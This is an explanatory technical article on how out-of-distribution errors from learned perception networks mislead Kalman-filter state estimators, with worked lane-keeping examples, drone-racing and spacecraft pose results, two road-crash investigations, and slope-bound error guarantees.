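# Out-of-distribution errors of learned perception in state estimation

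## How a state estimator uses a camera

State estimation means working out the current condition of a moving system, such as a car's position, heading and speed, from a model of how the system moves and a stream of imperfect measurements. Spacecraft, aircraft and ships have navigated with it since the 1960s. Drones, robots and self-driving cars now often carry a camera, and a neural network turns each image into a few numbers that the estimator can use, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. The network learned to do this from example images. If an image is unlike those examples, engineers call it out-of-distribution, and the network's output can be wrong by any amount that its range allows. The wrong output still arrives on time and in the same form as a correct one, such as a distance in metres. Engineers have tried several ways of bounding the resulting error.

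### One cycle of the Kalman filter

The quantities that describe the system now make up its state, x. A state estimator (control engineers also say filter, or observer) is an algorithm that uses two models to estimate x. The motion model gives the next state from the present one and from the commands sent to the motors or the steering. The measurement model gives the reading that a sensor should produce in a given state, together with the noise on that reading. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, write the linear case, up to a change of letters, as

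xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ₋₁ + wₖ₋₁

yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

Here k is the time step, u is the command, y is the measurement, and the matrices A, B and C are known. The disturbance w and the measurement noise v are normally distributed with zero mean and covariances Q and R, and each is independent of the other and of its own past values.

Rudolf Kalman published the standard estimator for such a system, the Kalman filter, in 1960. It stores an estimate x̂ of the state and a covariance P, which measures how far x̂ is likely to be from the true state. In each cycle, the filter predicts both one step ahead with the motion model, then corrects them with the new measurement.

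Suppose a car is on a straight road, and x is its sideways distance from the lane centre in metres, positive to the left. The steering angle and wheel speed give its sideways speed u, and a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, so A = 1 and B = 0.1. A sensor outputs the sideways distance directly, so C = 1. The last estimate was 0.30 m with a variance of 0.008 m² (a standard deviation of about 9 cm), Q is 0.002 m², and R is 0.040 m² (a standard deviation of 20 cm). The car drifts left at 0.5 metres per second, and the sensor then outputs 0.60 m.

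| Step | Formula | Value for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the state | x̂⁻ = A x̂ + B u | 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35 m |
| Predict the variance | P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + Q | 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010 m² |
| Compute the gain | K = P⁻Cᵀ (C P⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹ | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.040) = 0.2 |
| Form the innovation | y − C x̂⁻ | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 m |
| Correct the state | x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (y − C x̂⁻) | 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
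| Correct the variance | P = (I − K C) P⁻ | 0.8 × 0.010 = 0.008 m² |

The innovation is the measurement minus the estimator's prediction of it. If the models are right, its variance is C P⁻Cᵀ + R, here 0.050 m². That is a standard deviation of about 22 cm, so an innovation of 25 cm is unremarkable. The gain K sets how much of the innovation goes into the estimate. In this example K is 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way from the prediction to the reading. If the sensor were perfect (R = 0), K would be 1 and the estimate would equal the reading. A perfect prediction (P⁻ = 0) would make K 0, and the reading would have no effect.

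The variance ends the cycle where it began, at 0.008 m². When Q and R are constant, as Welch and Bishop point out, the gain and the variance soon settle to fixed values like this one. An engineer can compute these values before the system moves, because the measurement y doesn't appear in the formulas for P or K. The accuracy that the filter reports therefore depends on the values entered for Q and R, not on the readings. Engineers usually set R by taking sample measurements beforehand and computing their variance. This is reasonable for a thermometer or a range finder, but a camera's samples are images, and the computed variance applies to images like those sampled.

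### Where the measurement model comes from

For many sensors, C or its nonlinear counterpart follows from geometry. If a radio beacon is a distance s ahead of the car, at sideways position b, the measured range should be √(s² + (b − x)²). This formula is not linear in x, so an engineer would use the extended Kalman filter, which computes the predicted reading from the full formula and uses the formula's slope at the predicted state as C. According to *KILO-EKF* (Guo, Forbes and Barfoot, 2026), measurement models typically come from sensor geometry, calibration and prior knowledge of the surroundings, but even radio ranges become hard to model once something blocks the line of sight between transmitter and receiver.

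A camera can belong to this class too. In the pinhole model, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a single hole onto the sensor, so a point's place in the image depends only on its direction. If the car's camera faces straight along the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a post stands 20 m ahead and 2 m to the left of the lane centre, the post should appear 1,000 × (2 − x)/20 = 100 − 50x pixels to the left of the image centre. This is 82.5 pixels at the predicted x of 0.35 m. If software finds the post at 80 pixels, the innovation is −2.5 pixels. Since C is −50 pixels per metre, this corresponds to the car being 5 cm further left than predicted. The calculation needs no training data, but it does need a surveyed post and software that finds the post in the image.

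On an ordinary road without the post, the estimator has to get x from the whole image, including lane paint, kerb, asphalt, parked cars and shadows. The physics of light is well understood, so a graphics program could compute the image from x if it also had every surface and its reflectance, the position of the sun, the film of water on the road and the van that stopped there a minute ago. Nobody can supply that list for an open road. *Data Assimilation with surrogate measurement equations* (Arzeo, Chessa and colleagues, 2026) states that classical Kalman filtering assumes the relation between state and measurement can be written analytically, up to a random error. The unlisted causes in an open scene are not a random error in that sense, since a low sun, for example, changes thousands of pixels together and keeps them changed for an hour.

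### Learning the model forwards or backwards

An engineer can instead learn the measurement model from data, by collecting pairs of states and readings and fitting a function that predicts the reading from the state. This function replaces the geometric formula. Guo and colleagues do this for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that carries radio ranging sensors and a downward-facing laser. They expand the state into a long list of features, fit a linear map from the features to the reading in a single closed-form calculation, and estimate the noise covariance R from the residuals. They leave the rest of the extended Kalman filter unchanged. On real flight data, the learned model gave better accuracy than geometric models calibrated on data, and much better accuracy than imperfect geometric models. However, each of these sensors produces only a few numbers at a time.

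Some forward maps do predict whole images. *GSFeatLoc* (2025) uses a 3D Gaussian splatting model of the scene, a cloud of soft coloured blobs fitted in advance to photographs. Given a first guess at the camera's pose (its position and orientation), the method renders the image and depth map expected from that pose, then matches features between the rendered and real images to refine the guess. Like a Kalman filter, it compares a prediction with a measurement, here using whole images. The method needs earlier photographs of the place, and its renderings will show the lighting in those photographs even if the lighting has since changed.

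If nobody has captured a place, its forward map would have to be learned, and the size of the image makes this difficult. A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels holds 1.44 million numbers. A learned model would have to predict all of them, including the clouds, to recover a single sideways distance, and the gain formula would require inverting a matrix with 1.44 million rows. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) describes another difficulty, in proving that the estimate converges to the true state. Its method of designing an observer searches for a certificate of convergence with a technique that handles polynomials. The matrix C enters that search, and with a learned forward map C consists of the derivatives of a deep network, which are not polynomials.

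The alternative is to learn the inverse map, from the image to the part of the state that it shows. *Backprop KF* (2016), an early account of this approach, observes that camera images come from a complex and highly nonlinear process, but that a short vector extracted from the image can often carry all of its information about the state. A network learns to output that vector, and a Kalman filter uses it as its measurement. *Differentiable and Stable Long-Range Tracking of Multiple Posterior Modes* (2024) goes further and says that modelling the distribution of images is arguably harder than the estimation problem it is meant to help solve. That seems right for a car in a lane, since generating an image of the road is harder than locating the car on it.

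For the inverse map, Chou and colleagues require each image to correspond to one value of the quantity sought. Their example is a car whose state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. A single frame from its onboard camera can fix the position and heading among known obstacles but does not reveal the speed, so their network outputs only the first three numbers. The observer recovers the speed over time from the way successive positions fit the motion model. For the car in its lane, the condition holds while some marking or kerb is in view. Under fresh snow, two different sideways positions can produce practically the same white image, and training cannot help because the image lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

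An inverse map also discards information that could reveal an unusual image. An estimator with a forward map predicts the whole image, so an unexpected object or strange lighting would cause a mismatch across many pixels. With an inverse map, the innovation compares only the few numbers the network outputs with their predicted values. If those numbers happen to be plausible, the filter can't detect that the image was unusual.

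### The virtual sensor

Kloss, Martius and Bohg (2020), in *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter*, call a network in this role a virtual sensor, since the filter treats its output as it would treat a reading from a physical device. The most convenient notation comes from Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, who study a vehicle steered by means of a dashboard camera:

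y = p(z) = Cx + e, with z = q(x)

The vehicle's state is x, and q is the process that turns a state into an image, including the effects of the road, the light, the lens and the camera chip. No formula for q is known, but each camera frame gives its output, the image z. The perception network p maps z to a short vector y, which the estimator uses as a measurement. The known matrix C picks out the part of the state that the network is supposed to output. In Chou and colleagues' car model, whose state has four numbers, C has three rows and four columns, with a single 1 in each row and zeros in the column for speed. In the lane example, C is the number 1. The perception error e is the network's output minus the true value of what it estimates.

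The scheme is attractive because the equation has the same form as yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ. Everything nonlinear and unknown is in e, so the well-tested methods for linear measurements apply to the rest. Kloss and colleagues therefore reduce their measurement model to a matrix that selects components of the state.

Substituting for z gives e = p(q(x)) − Cx. If q is a fixed function, then e, unlike v, is a fixed function of x, so a car that returns to the same spot gets the same image and the same error. The filter assumes that v has zero mean and is independent from one step to the next, but these assumptions aren't justified for e. For example, a car that stays beside a confusing patch of repaired asphalt receives the same wrong reading ten times a second. Dean and colleagues take it as clear that perception errors will not follow a normal distribution, and they look for a limit on how fast e can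 grow with distance from the training states instead of a variance.

The network can also estimate its own noise. In the filters that Kloss and colleagues built, the network outputs a covariance R along with the measurement for each image, so the gain falls when the image is poor. According to them, this drastically improved accuracy in the earlier *Backprop KF* experiments when other objects hid the tracked object. However, the network learns to estimate the covariance from the same training images as the measurement.

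Writing q as a function of x alone also hides the fact that, on a real road, the image depends on much more than the state. Dean and colleagues mention in a note that q could be random, to represent noise and an uncertain environment. Chou and colleagues give their image function a second argument for external parameters such as the placement of obstacles. When dusk falls, q changes even if x does not, and so does the error function e that somebody may have measured carefully at noon.

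### Noise and unfamiliarity

The term e combines two kinds of uncertainty, sensor noise and epistemic uncertainty. Sensor noise is the variation between readings taken under the same conditions. If the camera on a parked car takes a hundred frames, the network's output will vary by a few centimetres because the pixel values vary. Averaging the outputs removes most of this variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. If the network has seen only dry roads by day and the car is parked on a wet road at night, all hundred outputs may be half a metre off in the same direction, and their average would be too. More training images from wet nights would reduce this error but would do little to reduce the sensor noise.

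An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an input from conditions that the training data do not represent. This definition is loose. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) find that the term has no generally agreed precise meaning, and they distinguish two approaches to it. In the first, the images met in use come from a different probability distribution than the training images, as when engineers train a delivery drone's vision system on daytime pictures and then fly it at night. In that example, the frequency of different images has changed, but the correct answer for any given image has not. The second approach concerns a particular network and the inputs on which its output can be trusted.

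The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. A network may do badly on a rare image even when training and use share the same distribution, because the finite training set contained few images like it. It may also do well on some images from a new distribution. The second approach, which judges individual images, is more useful for an estimator because a filter must decide at each step what to do with one reading from one image. The first, which compares distributions, is easier to test because an experimenter can change the distribution by driving at night.

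### Swift, a racing drone

Swift, an autonomous racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, put these pieces together and worked at the limit of what its hardware could do. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, describes the system. Swift raced three human champions over 75 m laps through seven square gates and won 15 of 25 races, using only its onboard sensors and computer.

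Its position estimate came from two sources. The first was visual-inertial odometry, which tracks features from frame to frame and combines their apparent motion with accelerometer and gyroscope readings to estimate how far the drone has moved. It adds up small displacements, so its errors accumulate, and at racing speed motion blur makes the drift severe. The second source was a convolutional network, the only learned part of the estimator, which found the corners of the gates in each image. Since the gates' shape and their positions on a map of the track were known, the system could calculate the drone's position from the corners, using the same kind of pinhole geometry as in the roadside post example.

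A Kalman filter combined the two. Its state was the odometry's drift, described by three coordinates of offset and three of drift velocity. Each sighting of a gate corrected the drift estimate, which the system then subtracted from the odometry. To obtain R, Kaufmann and colleagues computed the pose from the detected corners and again from 20 slightly perturbed copies of them, and measured the scatter of the results. They based the size of the perturbations on the network's known average error in placing corners. R therefore varied with geometry, because the same error in pixels matters more for a distant gate, but it could not adjust for images on which the network did worse than its average.

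Kaufmann and colleagues also fitted a model of the perception errors, which they credited, together with a similar model of the flight dynamics, for Swift's success outside simulation. They flew the drone through the track three times, about 50 seconds in all, while an external motion-capture system recorded its true position. They subtracted the true state from the odometry estimate to get the error at each moment. To these errors they fitted nine Gaussian processes, one for each component of position, velocity and attitude. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a distribution of smooth curves consistent with the data. Each took the drone's true state as its input, so together they are an empirical version of the error function e(x), for the odometry rather than for the gate network. Kaufmann and colleagues then drew random error curves from the fitted models, added them to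 the simulator and continued training the control policy there.

In simulated tests with realistic errors in perception or dynamics, three competing controllers that had no model of these errors failed to finish a single lap. They improved when given the perception error model that Swift used, but only Swift's controller completed the track reliably. This is good evidence that a controller benefits from training with the errors it will meet, but not that it can handle other kinds of error. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the errors depended on the track, the surroundings and the sensors. The perception system also assumed that the track would look as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make the system fail. They suggest training the gate detector and the error model in more varied conditions.

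Later racing drones have dropped the motion-capture system. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single camera beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone's estimator, which combines a gate-finding network with a model of the drone's flight, can cope when half of the images are corrupted. The team had no true positions to compare against, so they tuned the system by drawing the gates where the estimated state implied they should appear and measuring the overlap with the gates the network had found. This overlap measures agreement between the estimate and the network, so it could not by itself reveal an error that both shared. The team's simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model the vision-based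 state estimation errors that occasionally caused crashes in real flight.

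## How perception errors arise outside the training data and mislead the estimator

Kaufmann and colleagues could model Swift's perception errors because they had measured them on the track where the drone would race. An engineer who wants to limit the error on a road the car has never driven has no such measurements, and has to infer the errors there from those measured elsewhere. How far those measurements generalize depends on what the engineer is willing to assume.

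### What finite data leave open

Engineers often say that a network can fail arbitrarily on out-of-distribution inputs. Strictly, this means that the recorded data can't rule out any error the output range allows on such an input, not that the error will be large. A network trained on daytime data may work well at night, but those data can't establish that it will.

To see why, suppose that engineers test the lane network at sideways positions 10 cm apart and find no error at any of them. The error function e(x) = 0 fits these tests, but so does

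e(x) = M sin²(10πx)

with x in metres. This function is zero at every multiple of 10 cm and equals M halfway between, and M can be 5 cm or 5 m. Testing every centimetre would rule it out, but not a function that oscillates ten times as fast. Hardly anyone expects a real network to behave like this. However, the reason for not expecting it is a belief about how quickly the error can change with position, and that belief did not come from the test results.

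The error e(x, c) depends on both the state x and the conditions c, which include light, weather and anything else that affects the image. If engineers test only on dry days, an error function that is zero on dry days and M on wet nights fits every test, however many dry days they add. A limit on how fast the error changes with x doesn't rule out this function, because the car can be at the same x in both conditions. The engineers would also need a limit on how fast the error changes with c, which requires a way to measure how different a wet night is from a dry day.

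Finite test data can bound how often a network makes large errors, but only on images from the same distribution as the test images. If the network makes no large error on n independent test images, its rate of large errors is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 test images without a large error put the rate below 0.1%. This bound does not cover images from a wet night, which come from a different distribution, and it does not limit how large the errors can be.

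Every useful bound on the perception error outside the training data therefore needs a further assumption. An engineer might assume that the error changes slowly between neighbouring states, or that future conditions follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. Other approaches assume that the scene's geometry is known, that some signal reliably indicates when the network's output is untrustworthy, or that another sensor's errors are independent of the camera's. The training data alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

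Without any assumption about the images, perception error has only a trivial bound. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) studies mountain car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a 20-by-30-pixel greyscale image. Its last layer limits the estimate to between −1.2 and 0.6, and the simulator limits the car's position to the same range. The error therefore cannot exceed 1.8 on any image, even one unrelated to the task. But 1.8 is the length of the whole track, so the bound gives a controller no information about the car's position.

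Waite and colleagues also compared the network's estimates on blurred and low-contrast images from the simulator with its estimates on images from a learned model of those effects. The two differed by at most 0.09, or 5% of the track. This is one-twentieth of the trivial bound, but it was observed only for blur and contrast within the ranges used in training.

Their other system, a one-tenth-scale racing car, did much worse. It steers with a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Earlier researchers had proved twelve neural-network controllers safe for an idealised model of the lidar, but all twelve crashed the real car at least some of the time. Metal surfaces had reflected beams away, so the scans showed gaps where there were walls. Covering these surfaces greatly reduced the number of crashes. Waite and colleagues trained a model of the reflections. The steering commands computed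 from modelled and real scans were close on average, but sometimes differed by 30 degrees, the full steering range. Only the trivial bound held for this difference. Reflections also make the smoothness assumption doubtful, because a small movement of the car can make a reflection appear or disappear.

### From synthetic images to real ones

The effect of a change in conditions has been measured unusually well for spacecraft. A spacecraft sent to repair or remove a dead satellite has to estimate the satellite's pose as it approaches, and a single camera suits this task because it is light and uses little power. Park and D'Amico (2022) explain in *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking* that collecting a large set of labelled photographs in orbit would cost too much, so engineers train the network on computer-generated images. The network may then rely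 on features that occur only in those images, and its accuracy can drop severely on real photographs. Researchers call the difference between the computer-generated and real images the domain gap.

To measure its effects, Park, D'Amico and their collaborators built the SPEED+ dataset. It has 60,000 renderings of a satellite called Tango and nearly 10,000 photographs of a mock-up in a robotic testbed at Stanford, which records the true pose for each photograph. For the "lightbox" photographs, illuminated panels imitate diffuse light reflected by the Earth. For the "sunlamp" photographs, a metal halide lamp imitates direct sunlight. This light produces stronger shadows and highlights and lowers the contrast of parts of the satellite, according to *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026).

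Stanford and the European Space Agency ran a competition on this dataset in 2021 and 2022, and kept the true poses of the photographs private. Entrants could train on labelled renderings and also on the unlabelled photographs. The winners had mean orientation errors of 3.19° on lightbox and 2.73° on sunlamp. Results varied widely. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) lists one entry with mean errors of 31.1° and 0.485 m on lightbox, compared with 3.2° and 0.105 m for the winner.

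Later networks did better without any photographs of the mock-up. The lowest published orientation errors come from Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*. They adapted DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network from Meta, using only the SPEED+ renderings. The network finds eleven known points on the satellite, and a geometric solver calculates the pose from their positions in the image. The table gives mean orientation errors from their paper, including those of EagerNet, the previous best.

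| System | Year | Trained on test photographs | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained, lightbox winner | 2022 | Yes, unlabelled | 3.19° | 4.30° |
| lava1302, sunlamp winner | 2022 | Yes, unlabelled | 6.66° | 2.73° |
| EagerNet | 2023 | No | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| Church and Nikolian | 2026 | No | 1.17° | 1.56° |

The comparison somewhat favours the last row, because Church and Nikolian cropped each photograph around the satellite's true position, while the other systems had to find the satellite first. Church and Nikolian also used the test photographs to choose some settings. When they chose these on half of the photographs and scored a single network on the other half, the errors were 1.22° and 1.52°, so the choice of settings made little difference.

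The improvement depended on both the network's size and its adaptation after general pretraining. A similarly trained network with 22 million parameters had errors of 3.60° and 5.19°. When Church and Nikolian left a 300-million-parameter version of DINOv3 unchanged and trained only a new output stage, the orientation error exceeded 30° in 18% of lightbox frames and 29% of sunlamp frames. They also trained three copies of their largest network that differed only in the random seed. Averaging each copy's output over four rotations of the image gave errors between 1.19° and 1.20° on lightbox frames but between 1.49° and 1.79° on sunlamp frames, so networks trained on the same renderings can agree under one kind of light and differ under another.

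Even the best configuration was wrong by more than 30° in 0.10% of lightbox frames (about seven) and 0.21% of sunlamp frames (about six). Several configurations of the 300-million-parameter network also produced one position that was wrong by at least 500 m, although the satellite was only a few metres from the camera. The network's points must lie inside the cropped image, but the solver that converts them to a distance has no comparable limit. An engineer would have to restrict the final pose as well as the network's output to get even a trivial bound.

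The photographs on which several of the smaller networks all failed were either nearly black or saturated with glare. Such images may be more common in real missions than in SPEED+, whose makers removed images with severe overexposure and glare, according to *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025).

Another remedy is to train on the new conditions as soon as photographs of them exist. *DOPER* (2026) reports the competition's score, which adds the orientation error in radians to the position error as a fraction of the distance. After training on the original renderings, its network scored 0.20 on both the lightbox and sunlamp photographs. Adding 10,000 renderings with more varied lighting lowered the scores to 0.12 on lightbox and 0.10 on sunlamp. Repeated training on the network's own accepted predictions for the unlabelled test photographs then lowered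 them to 0.047 and 0.058. Gross failures fell from 461 to 14 among the 6,740 lightbox photographs, and from 153 to 2 among the 2,791 sunlamp photographs.

These gains are large, but the network had trained on the same photographs used to score it, so the results measure adaptation to images already observed, as *DOPER* acknowledges. A spacecraft could adapt this way only after photographing its target in the relevant light, and its first photographs in any new light would still be out-of-distribution.

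### The forms of the error

Outside the training data, perception errors can violate the filter's assumption of independent, zero-mean, normally distributed noise in several ways, and the damage to the estimate depends on which violation occurs.

Heavy tails mean very large errors occur far more often than they would under a normal distribution. Church and Nikolian's 22-million-parameter network had a mean lightbox error of 2.20° on the 98.5% of frames where the error was at most 30°. The mean over all frames was 3.60°, so the remaining 1.5% must have been wrong by about 95° on average, contributing some 40% of the overall mean. In the lane filter described earlier, whose gain is 0.2, a single reading that is 10 m off moves the estimate by 2 m. Correct readings then remove a fifth of the remaining error in each cycle, leaving about 20 cm after a second, and the filter's reported variance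 stays the same throughout.

The error distribution can also have several peaks. Tango is nearly symmetric, and Church and Nikolian note that the worst errors are often mirrored poses. The errors then cluster around zero and around the mirror image. On a road, a network might locate the car correctly in half of the frames and place it in the neighbouring lane, 3.5 m away, in the rest. The filter's estimate would then stay around 1.75 m from the true position, roughly on the line between the lanes, where no reading had placed the car.

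A constant bias and correlation between frames are harder to notice, because each reading may look reasonable. Results in *DOPER* suggest how they affect a filter. Its network processed 2,371 photographs from a sequence in which the camera kept its distance while the satellite rotated. The mean orientation error per frame was 7.2°, and an unscented Kalman filter (a variant for nonlinear systems) reduced it to under 1°. The same filter reduced the position error only from 17.8 to 12.9 cm, and an offline method that also used later frames did no better. In the second orbit, the mean error was 12.8 cm along the viewing direction and only 1.0 cm across it. Most likely, the orientation errors varied from frame to frame and the filter averaged them out, while the error in distance had the same sign for long stretches, so it remained.

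Researchers have also measured how the distribution of errors changes between training and use for a network that doesn't use images. In *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics*, Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang (2026) trained a small network to estimate the velocity of a Vision60 four-legged robot from the angles, speeds and torques of its twelve joints. The training data came from a single 108-second run of about 75 m, with straight stretches and turns in both directions, and a motion-capture system supplied the true velocity. The errors closely followed a normal distribution on the training run but clearly did not on another run, especially in the forward direction. An engineer who set R from the training run would have had good reason to assume normal errors, but that assumption would have been wrong for the other run.

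Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the exercise with Spot, another four-legged robot, and trained the network on one sequence of the robot climbing stairs. In one of the estimators they tested, a Kalman filter used both the network's measurement and the covariance the network predicted for it. The position error was 2.1 m on the 197 m training sequence and 45.7 m on a 234 m sequence that went downstairs. A filter based on leg geometry, with no learned part, had an error of 8.7 m on the second sequence. The learned measurement did better on a 110 m walk through an atrium, where it gave an error of 0.45 m, against 2.3 m for leg geometry. On a walk across an overpass, both had errors of more than 40 m.

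### How the filter becomes overconfident

The effect of a bias is easiest to calculate for a parked car. Its sideways position is fixed, so Q = 0, and the engineer has set R to 1 m². If the filter starts with no prior information, it gives every reading equal weight, so after n frames the estimate is the average of the n readings and the reported variance is P = R/n.

Suppose something in the scene makes every reading 1 m too far to the left. After 100 frames, P is 0.01 m², so the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The estimate is still 1 m wrong, ten times the reported standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, an error that large is practically impossible, so a planning program that relied on P would rule out the car's true position. More data increase the mismatch. After 10,000 frames, or about 17 minutes at ten frames per second, the filter reports a standard deviation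 of 1 cm and the error is still 1 m.

If the readings have noise of variance σ² as well as a bias b, the mean squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

and only the second term shrinks as frames accumulate. Raising R doesn't solve the problem. With R at 4 m² the filter would report 0.2 m after 100 frames instead of 0.1 m, and it would reach 0.1 m after 400. Nor can the filter estimate the bias from the camera alone. Each reading is the sum x + b, and a car at 0 m with a bias of 1 m produces the same readings as a car at 1 m with no bias. To tell them apart, the filter needs prior knowledge or another sensor.

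Errors that fade over time do similar damage. Suppose each frame's error has a standard deviation of 1 m and a correlation of 0.9 with the previous frame's error, and the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. The average of 100 frames then has a standard deviation of about 0.41 m, roughly what six independent frames would give, while the filter computes 0.1 m.

For the moving car in the lane, Q is positive and the filter settles at a gain of 0.2. If a bias of 1 m appears suddenly, the estimate absorbs 89% of it within ten cycles, or one second, while the reported standard deviation stays at 9 cm. The first innovation is 1 m, or 4.5 times its expected standard deviation, which could trigger an alarm. But the innovation shrinks as the estimate moves towards the wrong readings, and it falls below two standard deviations in less than half a second. If the bias instead grows steadily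 to 1 m over a minute, as it might while the light fades, the average innovation is about 8 mm, which is far too small to notice among innovations with a standard deviation of 22 cm.

Kulkarni and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation of a walking robot. They scored the filter by its squared position error, scaled by the covariance that the filter reported. In three dimensions this score should average 3, and it was 3.1 with independent normal noise of the expected size. They then drew an error distribution with a nonzero mean for each run and kept it throughout the run. They set R to match the spread of errors over all runs. The score rose to 99.9, which corresponds to errors nearly six times as large as the filter reported, and the actual position error rose from 0.61 to 2.33 m. Although R was correct across all the runs, it was misleading within each one because the filter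 treated a persistent offset as independent noise at every step. This failure led them to build a filter that does not assume normal errors. Park and D'Amico built a filter for spacecraft that adjusts its process noise covariance Q during flight.

Overconfidence also occurs with perception methods that involve no learning. Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, point out that the usual formula for the uncertainty of a visual map assumes that features are matched correctly between images, so it underestimates the uncertainty when the matches are wrong. They class a stereo camera's errors on surfaces without texture as epistemic uncertainty, like the errors of a network trained outdoors and used indoors; in both cases, the method's assumptions do not hold.

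### Two road investigations

Crash investigations show how perception errors affect a complete vehicle, although they seldom isolate a single cause. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the vehicle's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her until the crash but repeatedly changed its classification of her.

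The system predicted where an object would go from its class and from its previously detected positions. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. For an object classed as "other", meaning unknown, it also assumed no destination, and so it predicted that the object would stay still. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
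|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, unchanged | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, unchanged | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
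| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

The sensors had located the woman well before the crash, and her successive positions would have shown that she was moving across the road. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded those earlier positions, which could have corrected its unstable classification. The classifications came from radar and lidar, so this was not a camera failure. The NTSB did not investigate whether the scene resembled the system's training data. The system did not assign a destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

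Other causes contributed. The system was designed to suppress braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, and the operator had been looking down at her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and oversight of operators. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and relies only on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that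 stage on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system.

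These are an agency's concerns, not findings of a defect, and the documents do not establish that the images were out-of-distribution. Glare can instead remove the information from an image, as fresh snow on a road does. If the account is right, the perception and the software meant to flag its failures both failed on the same images. A safety method that relies on such a warning would have received it too late or not at all.

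The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including one about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation does not appear to have closed or led to a recall so far.

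## Bounding the error near the training data

The simplest assumption that rules out sudden large errors is that the perception error changes slowly with the state. If the lane network is 5 cm off at one position, it can be only a little worse when the car is 10 cm further left. Dean and colleagues used this assumption to prove that a suitably designed controller keeps a camera-steered vehicle close to the training states, and that the perception error then stays below a limit that an engineer can calculate beforehand. To their knowledge, this was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system.

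### The slope bound

Each training image comes with the state a in which the camera took it, so an engineer can compute the network's error e(a) there. Dean and colleagues assume that, for every state x within some radius r of a,

|e(x) − e(a)| ≤ S |x − a|

The bars denote the size of a vector, usually its largest component, and S is the slope bound. In the lane example, both sides are in metres, and S = 0.2 means that the error changes by at most 2 cm for every 10 cm between the car and the training position.

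A limit on the error itself follows in one step. The error at x is the error at a plus the change between the two, so

|e(x)| ≤ |e(a)| + |e(x) − e(a)| ≤ |e(a)| + S |x − a|

If the network was 5 cm off at a training position and the car is now 30 cm from that position, the error is at most 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 cm.

If the engineer can tolerate an error of γ, the trusted region consists of the states where this limit is at most γ for at least one training state within the radius r. Dean and colleagues call this region the safe set. It extends around each training state to a distance of (γ − |e(a)|)/S or r, whichever is smaller. For γ = 20 cm and S = 0.2, it extends 50 cm on either side of a training position with an error of 10 cm, and 90 cm on either side of one with an error of 2 cm.

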